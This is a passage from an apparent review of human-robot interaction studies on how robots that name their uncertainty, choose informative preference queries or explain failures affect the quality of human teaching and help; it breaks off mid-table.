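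Each person taught the robot in three conditions, and the researchers balanced the order. In one, the person heard only a request to show the robot how to move the mug. In another, the robot first carried the mug the way it had learned so far, then made the request. In the third, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. An experimenter read the robot's lines aloud in all three.

After some practice, participants did two tasks in each condition. The underspecified feature was distance from people in one task and from the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, 216 in total. The researchers added each person's demonstrations to a fixed set of earlier ones, trained a reward function on the combined set and used it to select paths. They scored these paths by the true reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best paths in the test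 set.

| Condition | Mean change in reward | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Time per demonstration | Preferred by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bare request | −0.018 | 28.1 | 17.3 s | 2 people |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 14.6 s | 5 people |
| Robot names its uncertainty | +0.021 | 25.6 | 16.6 s | 5 people |

The robot improved only when it named its uncertainty, and the difference from each of the other two conditions was highly significant. In those conditions, the extra demonstrations made the learned reward slightly worse on average. But the effects were small. The gap between naming the uncertainty and making a bare request was 0.039, about 4% of the range.

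Neither workload nor time differed significantly between conditions, although the researchers had expected explanations to make teaching less taxing by giving people less to think about. This is unsurprising, since people guided the same arm through much the same movement each time.

Participants' preferences were also split. Some who preferred to watch the robot first liked having a concrete path to correct. Some who preferred the named uncertainty liked not having to do several things at once. One participant who preferred the bare request said that knowing what had confused the robot made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

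Participants liked watching the robot as much as hearing its uncertainty, but watching helped the robot no more than a bare request did. Those who watched often misjudged which feature was the problem. A path that passes too close to a laptop also has a height, a tilt and a distance from people, so someone who sees it once has to guess which of these features the robot got wrong.

### A better answer, or a better-interpreted one

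The conditions compared in the table differed both in what people heard or saw and in how the robot processed their demonstrations. Merker and colleagues reweighted the demonstrations only where the robot had named a feature, because only naming it gave the robot grounds to assume that the person had attended to it. In the other two conditions, the robot gave every feature equal weight.

The researchers recalculated the results to separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the reweighting. When they left out the reweighting for demonstrations given after the explanation, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, practically the same as in the other two conditions. They then applied the reweighting in all three conditions. The gap narrowed substantially and none of the remaining differences was significant, although they still favoured the explanation.

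The explanation may have improved the demonstrations themselves, so that they contained more of what the robot needed. Or it may have mainly improved how the robot interpreted them. In that case, the demonstrations were about as useful as they would have been anyway, but because the robot had named the laptop, it could reasonably assume that people had paid attention to the laptop.

People teaching robots can certainly give better answers. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) report in *Showing versus Doing* that people demonstrate a task differently when they mean to teach it than when they simply do it, and that even standard learning algorithms learn better from the teaching demonstrations. Because these algorithms make no allowance for teaching, the demonstrations themselves must be better. But participants in the mug experiment knew in every condition that they were teaching, so any such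 benefit was already present after the bare request.

Teachers can also give better demonstrations when they learn about the robot's progress. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) reports that the kind of feedback teachers received significantly affected how efficiently they taught. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) had ten people teach a robot that had never seen one part of a task, either the first or the last. Participants guided the arm through the whole task once, while a signal rose wherever the robot was uncertain, and then retaught only the part they thought it was missing. The signal was a percentage on a screen, an inflatable pad on the table or an inflatable sleeve around the robot's arm.

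With the sleeve, people taught for less time, and their demonstrations reduced the robot's uncertainty more than with the screen or the pad. The robot used the same learning algorithm each time, so the advantage must have come from the demonstrations. But the study has no condition without a signal, so it compares ways of communicating an uncertainty and cannot show whether communicating it helps. It also measures how confident the robot became, which is not the same as how well it learned the task.

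A missing part of a task is also easier to teach separately than a feature. People can demonstrate the last part of a movement and leave out the rest. The robot in *Enabling Robots to Identify Missing Steps in Robot Tasks* (2023) names the actions it lacks, so that people demonstrate only those. The researchers tried this in a pilot with five doctoral students, hoping to save time and shorten the demonstrations. A feature such as a mug's distance from a laptop can't be demonstrated by itself, because every movement of the mug also has a height and a tilt, and the robot has to decide whether to learn from them.

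How the robot decides this can matter even when people hardly change their behaviour. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) had 12 people correct a robot by pushing its arm as it carried a cup. A push meant to bring the cup closer to the table often tilted it too. One version of the robot learned about every feature a push changed, and another learned only about the feature that changed most.

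When the robot started out wrong about both the height and the tilt, the selective version learned a reward closer to the true one. When the robot was wrong only about the height, the selective version did better on tilt but worse on height. People pushed about as hard and for about as long with both versions. They knew which version they were using, so they may have adjusted their pushes in other ways, but most of the difference probably came from how the robot interpreted the pushes.

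The selective robot had to guess from the push which feature the person meant to correct. A robot that has just asked about the laptop has better grounds for its assumption. Naming the uncertainty therefore helps the robot interpret the demonstration, and the recalculated results for the mug experiment suggest that this accounted for most of the benefit. In their introduction, Merker and colleagues make the stronger claim that real users give more informative demonstrations when the robot names the feature. If that were the main effect, one would expect some sign of it when the robot gave all features equal weight, or a clear difference between conditions when it reweighted features in all of them, but the results showed neither.

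These results do not rule out better answers. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The explanation could also have improved the demonstrations in one respect and worsened them in another. Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the mug tilt. A robot that gives all features equal weight will then lower its estimate of how much tilt matters, which could cancel out whatever it learned about the laptop. The demonstrations would then be better only for a robot that allowed for the effect of its question and mostly ignored the tilt.

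### How people's demonstrations changed

The great majority of people reported afterwards that they had emphasised the feature the robot named, which suggests that they responded to the explanation. This is weak evidence on its own, since people who have just been asked to focus on the laptop are likely to say that they did.

The movements changed too. Merker and colleagues averaged each feature for each person, then calculated the standard deviation of these averages across people. The table gives the standard deviation after the explanation as a multiple of that after the bare request.

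| Feature | Robot named the distance from people | Robot named the distance from the laptop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from people | 4.5 (named) | 2.0 |
| Distance from the laptop | 3.4 | 2.2 (named) |
| Tilt of the mug | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Height above the table | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Every feature the robot did not name became more variable. The researchers take this as a sign that people paid less attention to those features, as the reweighting assumes. But in both tasks the named feature became the most variable. If wider variation is a sign of less attention, then people also paid less attention to the feature they had been asked to focus on, which is hard to believe.

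The researchers' better explanation is that people understood the sentence in two ways. Some took uncertainty about the distance from the laptop as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, and came closer to the laptop than they had in the other conditions. Others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. Each person may well have been consistent, since these figures measure differences between people. But the two groups changed their demonstrations in opposite directions, so the average hardly changed. On the researchers' scale, the average for distance from people was 0.418 after the explanation and 0.412 after the bare request. For distance from the laptop, it was 0.380 and 0.378.

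The explanation changed what people did, but there is little sign that it made them better at showing how to handle the named feature. This may be partly because the robot said which feature it was uncertain about, but not what it didn't know about that feature. A more specific statement, such as "I don't know how close to the laptop I may go", would probably have produced more uniform demonstrations. The researchers suggest adding pictures of the intended behaviour.

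The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the reason from the effect of the instruction, because the robot explained why it was asking and then told people what to focus on. A robot that said only "Show me how to move the mug, focusing on the laptop" would direct attention to the same place without explaining why it asked, and might do just as well. The reason would add something only if it made people more willing to follow the instruction or helped them understand it better, and no condition in the study tested this.

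### How everyday teaching would differ

The participants heard all four objectives just before they began, including the one the robot was about to ask about. The researchers did this so that everyone would care about every feature and only attention would differ, but it may also have reduced the difference they were looking for. Someone just reminded to stay away from electronics will probably take some care around the laptop even after a bare request. This could explain why the reweighting narrowed the gap so much. If people attended to all four features to some extent, a robot that looked only at the laptop distance would find usable information in almost any demonstration.

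At home, nobody reads the owner a list of objectives first. If she neglected the laptop in her first ten demonstrations, she will probably neglect it in the next three unless the robot mentions it. A robot that reweights without having named the laptop will treat her careless movements as careful ones. In the earlier example, the robot makes this mistake when it assumes b₁ = 1, although the true value is 0.1, and concludes that the laptop hardly matters. The explanation may therefore help more at home than it did in the laboratory, because it changes what the person attends to and makes the robot's assumption true. This is a reasonable prediction, but the study did not test it.

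Another limitation is that participants added to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, so they were not repairing gaps in their own teaching. The researchers also chose in advance which feature the robot would name, and it was always the right one, so the experiment did not test the effect of naming the wrong one. People who had taught the robot themselves might understand the question more easily, because they could remember what they had been concentrating on. But they might find it harder to answer if they had neglected the laptop because keeping the mug away from it was physically awkward.

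Telling her about the problem does not make the movement easier. Merker, Walker and Bobu similarly object in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) that a request for more demonstrations puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to convey the feature. In that later study, the robot instead offers a choice between two behaviours along with its explanation.

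## Explanations attached to choices between two behaviours

People find it less physically tiring to choose between two behaviours than to demonstrate one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues compared workload ratings from people who answered explained preference queries with ratings from those who had guided the robot's arm in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for choices and 31.7 for demonstrations. With physical demand excluded, workload was similar (20.1 for choices and 22.7 for demonstrations).

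Choices therefore save people physical work, but people can still overlook the feature the robot most needs to learn about. Someone who watches two clips of a robot carrying a mug has to weigh the mug's distance from the laptop and from people, its height and its tilt all at once.

### How a robot learns from choices

In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice depends on how far apart the two options' scores are. Merker and colleagues add a rationality weight for each feature, as they did for demonstrations. If options A and B differ by d₁ on the first feature, d₂ on the second and so on, then

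P(person picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁w₁d₁ + b₂w₂d₂ + …)))

As before, the w's measure how much each feature matters to the person, and the b's measure how strongly each feature influenced her. The b's can now change from one question to the next, so the robot can assume she attends to different things after different instructions.

After each choice, the robot shifts its belief towards the weights that made the choice likely. It then has to decide which two clips to show next. Merker and colleagues use a rule from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, which picks the pair with the greatest expected information:

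expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | weights)

The first term is how unsure the robot is about the person's answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew her weights, averaged over all the weights it considers possible. The rule favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person finds easy to give.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed this rule because a popular older rule, which selects questions to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible, can produce questions that nobody can answer. A robot learning how fast to move, on a scale from 0 to 10 metres per second, might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would eliminate half the range, but the two clips look the same. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that a pair of identical clips gets the highest possible score under the older rule.

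The newer rule gives such questions a low score. Suppose the robot thinks the person is equally likely to prefer slow or fast movement. If the clips show 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, she is about equally likely to choose either one whatever her preference, so both terms are about 1 bit and the expected information is about zero. If the clips show 2 and 8 metres per second and she picks the one she prefers 90% of the time, the expected information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

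Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Participants found the newer rule's questions easier in every task. The researchers asked about the learned behaviour only in the simulated tasks, where participants preferred what the robot had learned from the newer rule's questions. None of the questions came with an explanation, so a robot can make answering easier just by choosing better questions.

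### Starting from what earlier teaching got right

Before it asks anything, the robot needs an initial belief about the weights, called a *prior*. It can take this from earlier demonstrations, but they mislead it about any feature the person neglected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true weight for distance from people is 0.4, but the demonstrations have led the robot to believe it is about 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each pair of clips differs by one unit on this feature alone and b is 5, the person would have to pick the path farther from people 14 times in a row before the robot considered 0.4 as likely as 0.05.

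Merker and colleagues correct the belief before the first question. The robot sorts the features into three groups, using the detection method from the demonstration study, and treats each differently in what the researchers call an *informed prior*:

- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps both its estimates and its confidence in them.
- For underspecified features, it discards the estimates and makes the belief flat, so that it favours no value over another.
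- For irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, it centres the belief on zero. A language model labels each feature ten times, and the more often it answers "irrelevant", the more tightly the robot holds the weight to zero.

The robot is now unsure mainly about the features the person neglected, so the rule for choosing questions automatically selects clips that differ on those features.

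The researchers tested the informed prior in 20 simulated set-ups, each with one or two neglected features. It beat the standard prior by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. They then ran some of the learned behaviours on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the arm still carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions with the standard prior, but kept clear of it with the informed prior.

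The method depends on sorting the features correctly. If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, it throws away good information and performs worse until the person's answers replace that information.

### What an instruction to focus does to the answer

In the conditions with an explanation, the robot's message named the feature it was uncertain about and asked people to focus on that feature when comparing the clips. The robot then set the b's of all other features to zero, assuming that people would ignore those features completely.

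To see why this assumption matters, suppose a woman's true weights are 0.8 for distance from the laptop and 0.4 for distance from people. Option A is one unit worse than option B on the laptop and one unit better on people, and b is 5 for any feature she attends to.

- If she weighs both features, the exponent's sum is 5 × (−0.8 + 0.4) = −2, and she picks A with probability 0.12.
- If she attends only to people, the sum is 5 × 0.4 = 2, and she picks A with probability 0.88.

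She now gives the opposite of her usual answer, although her wishes have not changed. If a robot asks her to focus on people but interprets her answers as if she had weighed everything, it will conclude that she cares more about distance from people than distance from the laptop, when the opposite is true. If it already treats the laptop's weight as fixed at 0.8, it will infer a weight of 1.2 for people, three times the true value.

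The robot makes the opposite mistake if it wrongly assumes that she followed the instruction. "Focus on this feature" can mean "consider nothing else" or "give this extra weight", and someone who takes it the second way may still give the laptop some attention. The table shows the weight for people that the robot would infer after many such choices, if it knows the laptop's weight. The true weight for people is 0.4.

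| What she attended to | How often she picks A | Inferred weight if the robot assumes she weighed both | Inferred weight if the robot assumes she considered only people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both features fully | 12% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| People fully, the laptop by half | 50% | 0.8 | 0 |
| People only | 88% | 1.2 | 0.4 |

A negative weight means the robot believes the user wants the mug close to people. If the user follows the instruction only halfway, the robot comes to believe that distance from people does not matter to her at all.

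The robot could avoid both mistakes by showing clips that differ only in their distance from people. She would then pick the farther path 88% of the time in all three cases, and both assumptions would lead to the correct weight. But once the robot has set the other b's to zero, differences in the other features no longer affect its calculation, so its rule for choosing questions doesn't steer it away from pairs like A and B.

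### Ten choices under four conditions

Merker and colleagues had 12 people answer queries in four conditions: the standard and the informed prior, each with and without an explanation. They counterbalanced the order of the conditions. Before each condition, participants heard the same four objectives as in the demonstration study and watched three example paths that the researchers had chosen using the true reward. The participants then made ten choices in each of two tasks.

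A simulated teacher, rather than the participants, had given the earlier demonstrations, neglecting the laptop in one task and people in the other. The researchers told the robot which feature the teacher had neglected, so the explanation always named the right one. The clips were animations because running arbitrary paths on a real arm would be unsafe.

After ten choices, the robot recovered a better reward function with the explanation than without it (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). The informed prior also helped (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001). Together, the two helped more than the sum of their separate effects (positive interaction, p = 0.002).

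| Condition | Reward gain over the standard prior alone (d_z) | Workload (NASA-TLX) | Mean rank (1 = most preferred) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard prior | – | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior | 1.36 | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard prior and explanation | 1.55 | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Informed prior and explanation | 5.84 | 17.2 | 2.08 |

The second column gives Cohen's d_z, the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains across participants. It measures how consistent a gain is, so a small improvement that nearly everyone shares can produce a very high value. The 5.84 means that the combination helped reliably, but it does not measure how much the mug's path improved. The explanation alone helped about as much as the informed prior alone.

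Explained queries were also easier to answer (p = 0.002), and participants better understood what information each one was meant to gather (p = 0.026). Workload fell by about 7 points with the standard prior and 8 with the informed one. It did not fall significantly in the demonstration study, perhaps because participants there still had to move the arm, whereas here most of the work was comparing the clips.

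The informed prior led to more useful questions but had no significant effect on ease, understanding or workload. This is somewhat surprising, because better-chosen questions felt easier to participants in two other studies, neither of which used explanations. One was by Bıyık and colleagues. In the other, participants found questions from *CRED* (2026), a method that also designs the scenes in which the robot acts, easier to judge and less mentally demanding. The results may differ because Merker and colleagues' standard robot already chose its questions by expected information, so there were fewer confusing ones to remove.

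The explanation did not significantly raise people's ratings of how well they felt they could express what the robot needed to learn (p = 0.113). But the two items on this scale were about whether the queries covered important parts of the task and whether they were wasted on things that didn't matter, so they measure people's opinion of the questions more than their sense of being able to express themselves. Participants ranked the explained conditions higher on average, but the differences between the four conditions were not significant (p = 0.231).

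### Did people give better answers?

The explanation changed what people read, how the robot interpreted their choices, and which clips it selected, since a pair that was equal on the named feature no longer counted as informative. When the researchers recalculated the demonstration study's results with the same weighting in every condition, most of the benefit disappeared. They report no such recalculation for the choice study, so its large effect reflects all three changes together and may not come from better answers.

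The simulations offer some indirect evidence. Simulated people given no explanation weighed all the features according to the true reward, with some random error, while those given one considered only the named features. As in the study with real people, the explanation also changed how the robot interpreted answers and chose clips. But with the standard prior, learning levelled off at a lower reward with the explanation than without it, in both scenes and with either one or two neglected features. With the informed prior, the explanation made little difference when there were two neglected features. When there was one, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined.

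If the changes in the robot's calculations were enough to produce the gain, the simulated robot should have benefited too. The gain therefore probably depended on something that real people do and simulated people do not. Real people may compare four features carelessly when nobody tells them which one to look at. If so, the explanation did improve their answers, at least on the named feature.

This inference is not conclusive. The study ended after ten choices, and the disadvantage in the simulations may have appeared later. The scoring may also have favoured the explanation, because the researchers compared the robot's behaviour with a reward function they had chosen themselves. Participants knew the four objectives but could only estimate their weights from the three example paths. A participant who cared more about the laptop than the researchers' weights implied would lower the robot's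 score if she weighed all four objectives, but not if she considered only the distance from people. The explanation spared participants from guessing the researchers' priorities, whereas a robot at home should learn its owner's priorities.

A better test would show everyone the same clips, give half the participants the explanation, and interpret all the answers under both assumptions. If answers given with the explanation led to a better reward under both assumptions, the explanation would have improved the answers themselves. If they did so only under the assumption that people ignored everything else, the benefit would come from people behaving as the robot assumed.

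### The cost of narrowing attention

Merker and colleagues attribute the decline in the simulations to a lack of information about trade-offs. The squares of the robot's weights cannot add up to more than 1, so as explained answers accumulate and the estimated weight of the named feature grows, the other weights have to shrink. The answers contain no information that would correct this, because the person has ignored the other features.

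In the earlier illustration, suppose that two clips differ by three units in distance from people. Someone who considers only that distance picks the farther path 99.8% of the time if the weight is 0.4, and practically always if it is 0.8. Her answers show that she wants the mug to stay away from people, but little about how much this matters to her. A choice between options A and B reveals much more about that if she weighs both features, because she then picks A 12% of the time if the weight for people is 0.4, and 50% if it is 0.8. She can't weigh both features if she follows an instruction to focus on people.

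Some participants felt this limitation. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features. Others welcomed the guidance. One of them found it easier to teach the robot after learning what it was unclear about.

It might be best to name the neglected feature at first and then let people weigh everything again. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes surer about that feature, but they do not know when to widen it or whether changing it halfway through would confuse people. The right moment could come early, since reward peaked after only a few questions in the simulations with a single neglected feature.

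Another way to direct attention is to ask people for their reasons. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had people compare two clips of a simulated car and then say which feature was most responsible for their preference. In their model, the probability that a person names a feature is proportional to exp(b × weight × size of the difference). For options A and B, with b again at 5, she would name the laptop with probability 0.88. The robot learns from her reply which feature matters more to her, and she doesn't have to ignore either of them.

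Ten people each answered 20 questions of this kind and 20 plain comparisons. They later compared the two resulting cars in new situations and preferred the one trained with the extra question 74% of the time. This is unsurprising, since a choice with a reason gives more information than a choice alone.

The pilot study is more relevant to whether the choices themselves improve. Basu and colleagues estimated how reliably a few people picked the option with the higher reward, using a single reliability parameter, b, for all features. Their estimate of b was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons with the extra question. With these values, a person would pick a clip that is better by half a unit of reward 69% of the time in plain comparisons and 94% of the time with the extra question.

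The researchers were surprised by this result and offer two possible reasons. The robot had selected clips that differed in only a few features, to make the answers about features more useful, and such clips may be easier to compare. Having to name a feature may also have helped, as most of the users thought it made them better at comparing. The pilot was too small and its conditions too different to separate these effects, so it only weakly suggests that people choose more carefully when they have to think about their reasons.

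### Showing what the robot knows through the choice of question

A robot can also communicate its uncertainty without explaining it in words. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) notes that the behaviours a robot asks people to label give them a sense of what it has learned. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey designed questions to make use of this.

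Their example is a robot that has learned where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. If it chooses paths only to gain information, it may show one that stays low and stacks the dishes correctly, and another that stays high and leaves them in the wrong place. The robot can learn about height from the answer, but the person watching will probably think it is confused about stacking too. If both paths stack the dishes correctly and differ only in height, she can see that it has already learned where they go.

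The method rests on a model of how people interpret the robot's last few questions. The person takes the average behaviour in the clips as a sign of what the robot has learned, and the differences between them as a sign of what it is unsure about. The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

expected information + λ × P(the person believes what the robot has actually learned)

When λ is zero, the robot ignores what the person will think. When λ is very large, the robot only communicates, so it might show one path that starts low and ends high and another that does the reverse. The person can see that the robot is unsure about height, but the robot learns nothing new from her answer because both paths have the same average height.

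Habibian and colleagues first tested whether people can tell from such questions what a robot has learned. Fifty people watched videos of a robot arm's questions and rated how well it understood three preferences. They correctly distinguished the preferences it knew from those it did not. All the questions were chosen only to communicate what the robot knew, so the survey could not show whether ordinary questions would have worked as well.

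Two studies with ten people each made that comparison, using questions that balanced the two aims. In one, participants taught a robot three tasks by answering eight questions per task. They found the balanced questions easier, more revealing and better focused than purely informative ones. But they gave similar ratings to the behaviour the robot finally learned from each kind of question (p = 0.233).

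In the other study, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve purely informative questions, participants were unsure whether it had learned any of their three preferences, but after twelve balanced questions they correctly identified the choice of cup as the one it had not learned. In a second task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions, but participants continued to the maximum of twelve when the questions were purely informative and stopped after about six when they were balanced.

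The main practical benefit was that people knew when to stop. There is no sign that individual answers became more useful, since the robot learned about as well with one kind of question as with the other. Merker and colleagues' explanation, by contrast, improved people's experience and the learned reward, possibly because people can read in a sentence which feature to judge but have to work it out from a pair of clips.

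Some of Habibian and colleagues' participants were unsure which part of a question to focus on when one path had the right height but stacked the dishes wrongly and the other stacked them correctly at the wrong height. The researchers had expected participants to choose based on whichever feature mattered more to them. Their working hypothesis is now that a question can vary several features at once when the robot is showing what it has learned, but should vary only one when the robot needs the answer.

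## The case that helpers need facts about the asker's situation

Participants in these teaching studies could watch the robot's paths and had just heard what mattered in the task. Other people a robot asks for help may know much less. Suppose a delivery robot stops in an office corridor and asks a passer-by, "Where am I?" She knows where she is, but not whether the robot needs the floor, the nearest room number or the name of the building. If the robot has mistakenly placed itself on the fourth floor instead of the third, she can't tell, and giving it the nearest room number may not help much.

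On this view, people give machines wrong answers because they don't know what the machine perceives or what has gone wrong, so the question should supply those facts. Kruijff and Brenner (2009), in *Phrasing Questions*, argued that a robot's question should make clear what it is about and what kind of answer the robot needs. How much the robot must explain depends on its common ground with the person, which is what they both already know. A robot that senses a corridor with a laser scanner may have little common ground with a person who looks at the signs on the doors.

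### Questions from a toy robot and a lost one

Stephanie Rosenthal, Anind Dey and Manuela Veloso addressed the problem in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (2009), and in 2012 they published two experiments on it. They were interested in people who happen to be near a robot, because having a supervisor watch the robot all the time is expensive. Unlike a supervisor, a bystander may not understand the robot's state or its question.

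*Ask The Right Question* (2012), a blog post about the experiments, describes how 48 Pittsburgh residents worked with the robots. In one experiment, a toy robot, RoboSapien V2, watched people build structures with children's blocks and asked for help identifying the blocks. In the other, a mobile robot led people through a building and asked for help determining its location. Participants had limited time for their own tasks and could ignore the robot. A person secretly operated both robots. This method, known as Wizard of Oz, lets researchers control exactly what a robot asks and when.

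The researchers varied four additions to the question. The example wordings in the table are invented.

| Addition | Example for a block | What the person gets from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context around the robot | "I am looking at the red block on top of the tower." | Which block the robot means |
| Predicted answer | "I think it is a cube." | A possible answer |
| Uncertainty | "I am not sure what shape it is." | A reason for the question |
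| Request for feedback on the sensors | "What should I look at to recognise it?" | A second question |

The same combination of additions produced the most accurate answers in both experiments. If the additions made no difference, this would happen only about 6% of the time, because four additions that can each be present or absent make 16 possible messages.

The researchers also asked experts in human-robot interaction which combination would work best. People answered less accurately with the experts' choice than with the one from the experiments. Experts may judge this poorly because someone who knows what a robot can see will find it hard to imagine being asked a question without that knowledge. Designers should therefore test their questions on people who don't know the robot.

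According to the blog post, the robots had to put a question in context to get a correct answer, and people answered more carefully when a robot expressed uncertainty. Context and uncertainty probably help in different ways, since a person who doesn't know which block the robot means can give a careful answer about the wrong one. According to the post, participants also responded more readily when the robots were uncertain, but did not seem to notice the uncertainty. If this summary is right, they can't have been reasoning from the robot's uncertainty as a fact about its situation.

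### People's own activities and strangers' email

If people answer badly because they lack facts, they should do better on questions about their own lives. Rosenthal and Dey (2010), in *Towards maximizing the accuracy of human-labeled sensor data*, asked people about both their own data and other people's. They varied the agent's uncertainty, the amount of context, the level of context, the predicted answer and a request for feedback. The level of context is how far the agent interprets its data. "Your phone is moving at 5 kilometres per hour" is low-level, while "you seem to be walking" is high-level.

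In the first study, people labelled their own activities for a program that recognised activities from sensor data. In the second, people sorted a stranger's emails into folders and used a stranger's work activities to judge how interruptible that person was. Rosenthal and Dey compared these answers with what the owners of the data had reported.

The second study's task is hard for an outsider because the right folder depends on how the email's owner files things. An email from a colleague about a conference could belong under "travel" or "research". If the agent says which other emails are already in each folder, the outsider can work out the owner's habits. She learns nothing about those habits from hearing that the agent is unsure where the email goes.

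*Paper Reading #21* (2011), a student's summary of the paper, reports that all five kinds of information helped, either by telling people more or by directing their thinking. When the agent asked for feedback, some people thought harder about why they had chosen a label and changed it to a better one. Unlike the other additions, the request for feedback contains no facts about the agent's situation. It resembles the extra question that Basu and colleagues asked people comparing two cars, which may also have made them choose more carefully.

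The student also reports that people were no more accurate when they already knew the data. This counts against the view that missing facts cause the errors, because people know far more about their own day than about a stranger's. But the comparison involved different tasks as well as different people. Someone may find it easier to recognise that a stranger is in a meeting than to say whether her own last ten minutes count as "working" or "taking a break". A fairer test would have the data's owner and a stranger label the same items, with and without context. If missing facts are the problem, context should help the stranger more than the owner.

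### Explaining a breakdown

*Help, Anyone?* (2016) distinguishes two situations in which a robot needs help. In the first, the robot asks because it knows its limits, such as having no arm or lacking part of a map. In the second, it has already broken down, and a person has to fix the problem. A mobile robot typically breaks down because it is too unsure of its position, cannot reach its goal or has hit an obstacle. These problems may look the same to someone who finds the robot standing still in a corridor, but they call for different remedies.

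In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which facts help people find the remedy for a robot's failure. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They combined five objects with six causes of failure, such as the object being missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects. Each cause had exactly one remedy.

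Participants first watched the robot succeed three times. They then saw six failures without any explanation, and had to name the cause and a solution for each. In the main part, they did the same for twelve more failures, this time in one of five conditions:

- One group still received no explanation.
- Another read which step had failed: "Robot could not find the object."
- A third group also read the cause: "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view."
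- The last two groups read the same information as the second and third, plus the last step the robot had completed, which in this example was scanning the objects around it.

The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who got everything right before seeing any explanation, since they wanted to study novices. This left 13 to 15 people in each condition. They measured how much each person's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong identifications, improved between the first six failures and the last twelve.

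People who read the cause of a failure became better at identifying it than those who read only which step had failed (p = 0.014) and those who read nothing (p = 0.0012). This is unsurprising because the explanation contained the answer. Someone who reads that the object is hidden from view can name the cause without understanding anything about the robot.

Identifying the remedy is a better test, since people had to work it out for themselves. Here too, people who read the cause improved more than those who read nothing (p = 0.007). Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people who read only which step had failed, though an earlier version of the work, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), does report one. One would expect an advantage because "could not find the object" could mean that the object is hidden or that it is missing, and moving things out of the way helps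 only if the object is there.

Das and colleagues conclude that the best explanation also includes the last completed step, but their evidence for this is thin. Their reported significant results compare people who read about the last step with people who read nothing. Everyone in the first group also read which step had failed, and half of them read the cause, so the comparison cannot show what the last step added.

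The researchers also separated faults that people could see in the pictures, such as an object out of reach, from faults inside the robot, such as a software error. If explanations work by supplying missing facts, they should help most with the internal faults. The results give this some support. For internal faults, people who read the fullest explanation improved significantly more at finding the remedy than those who read nothing (p = 0.044), while for visible faults no explanation significantly affected how well people found the remedy. But the researchers do not report a direct test of whether the benefit was larger for internal faults, and with about 14 people per condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

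In a second study, with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations. The researchers trained it on failures in the kitchen and tested it on an office with different objects. People who read its explanations found the remedy about as often as people who read hand-written ones, though their advantage over people without an explanation was not quite significant (p = 0.060). The researchers had trained ten versions and picked the one that did best on the same office failures the participants then saw, so it would probably do somewhat worse in a new building.

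### Asking for the remedy instead

Das and colleagues assumed that the robot knows what went wrong but not how to fix it. A robot that knows the fix can simply ask for it, and its remaining problem is wording the request so that the person understands it.

Tellex, Knepper and colleagues (2014), in *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, built a team of robots that assembled a small IKEA table in 48 steps. Something went wrong about once every two minutes. Before and after each step, the system checked that step's conditions, such as whether a robot was gripping the table leg it was about to screw in. If a condition wasn't met, the system looked up what a person could do to fix it and searched for a sentence to request that action.

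The obvious method is to pick the sentence that best describes the action, but it favours short, ambiguous sentences. If there are three white legs in the room, "Give me the white leg" describes handing over the right one perfectly well, and the person still doesn't know which one to take. Tellex and colleagues therefore had the robot estimate how likely the person was to understand the sentence as intended. In simplified form, for a sentence s and a desired action a,

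P(person does a | s) = fit(s, a) / Σ fit(s, a′)

where fit(s, a) measures how well the sentence describes the action, and the sum runs over every action the person might take it to mean.

In an example with invented numbers, "Give me the white leg" might fit each of the three legs with a score of 0.9. The person then picks the right one with probability 0.9/2.7, or one in three. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might fit the right leg with a score of 0.8 and each of the others with 0.1, which raises the probability to 0.8/1.0, or 80%. The first method would choose the short sentence because it has the higher score for the right leg, and the second would choose the long one because the person is more likely to pick correctly.

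The calculation resembles the Rational Speech Act model of questions, in which the person answering had to work out what the asker wanted. But here the robot does that work in advance, so the person has less to guess.

The researchers first tested the requests online. People saw a picture of a scene and a request, then chose which of five videos showed the action the robot wanted.

| Request | Example | Correct choices |
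| --- | --- | --- |
| Bare | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Best description of the action | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
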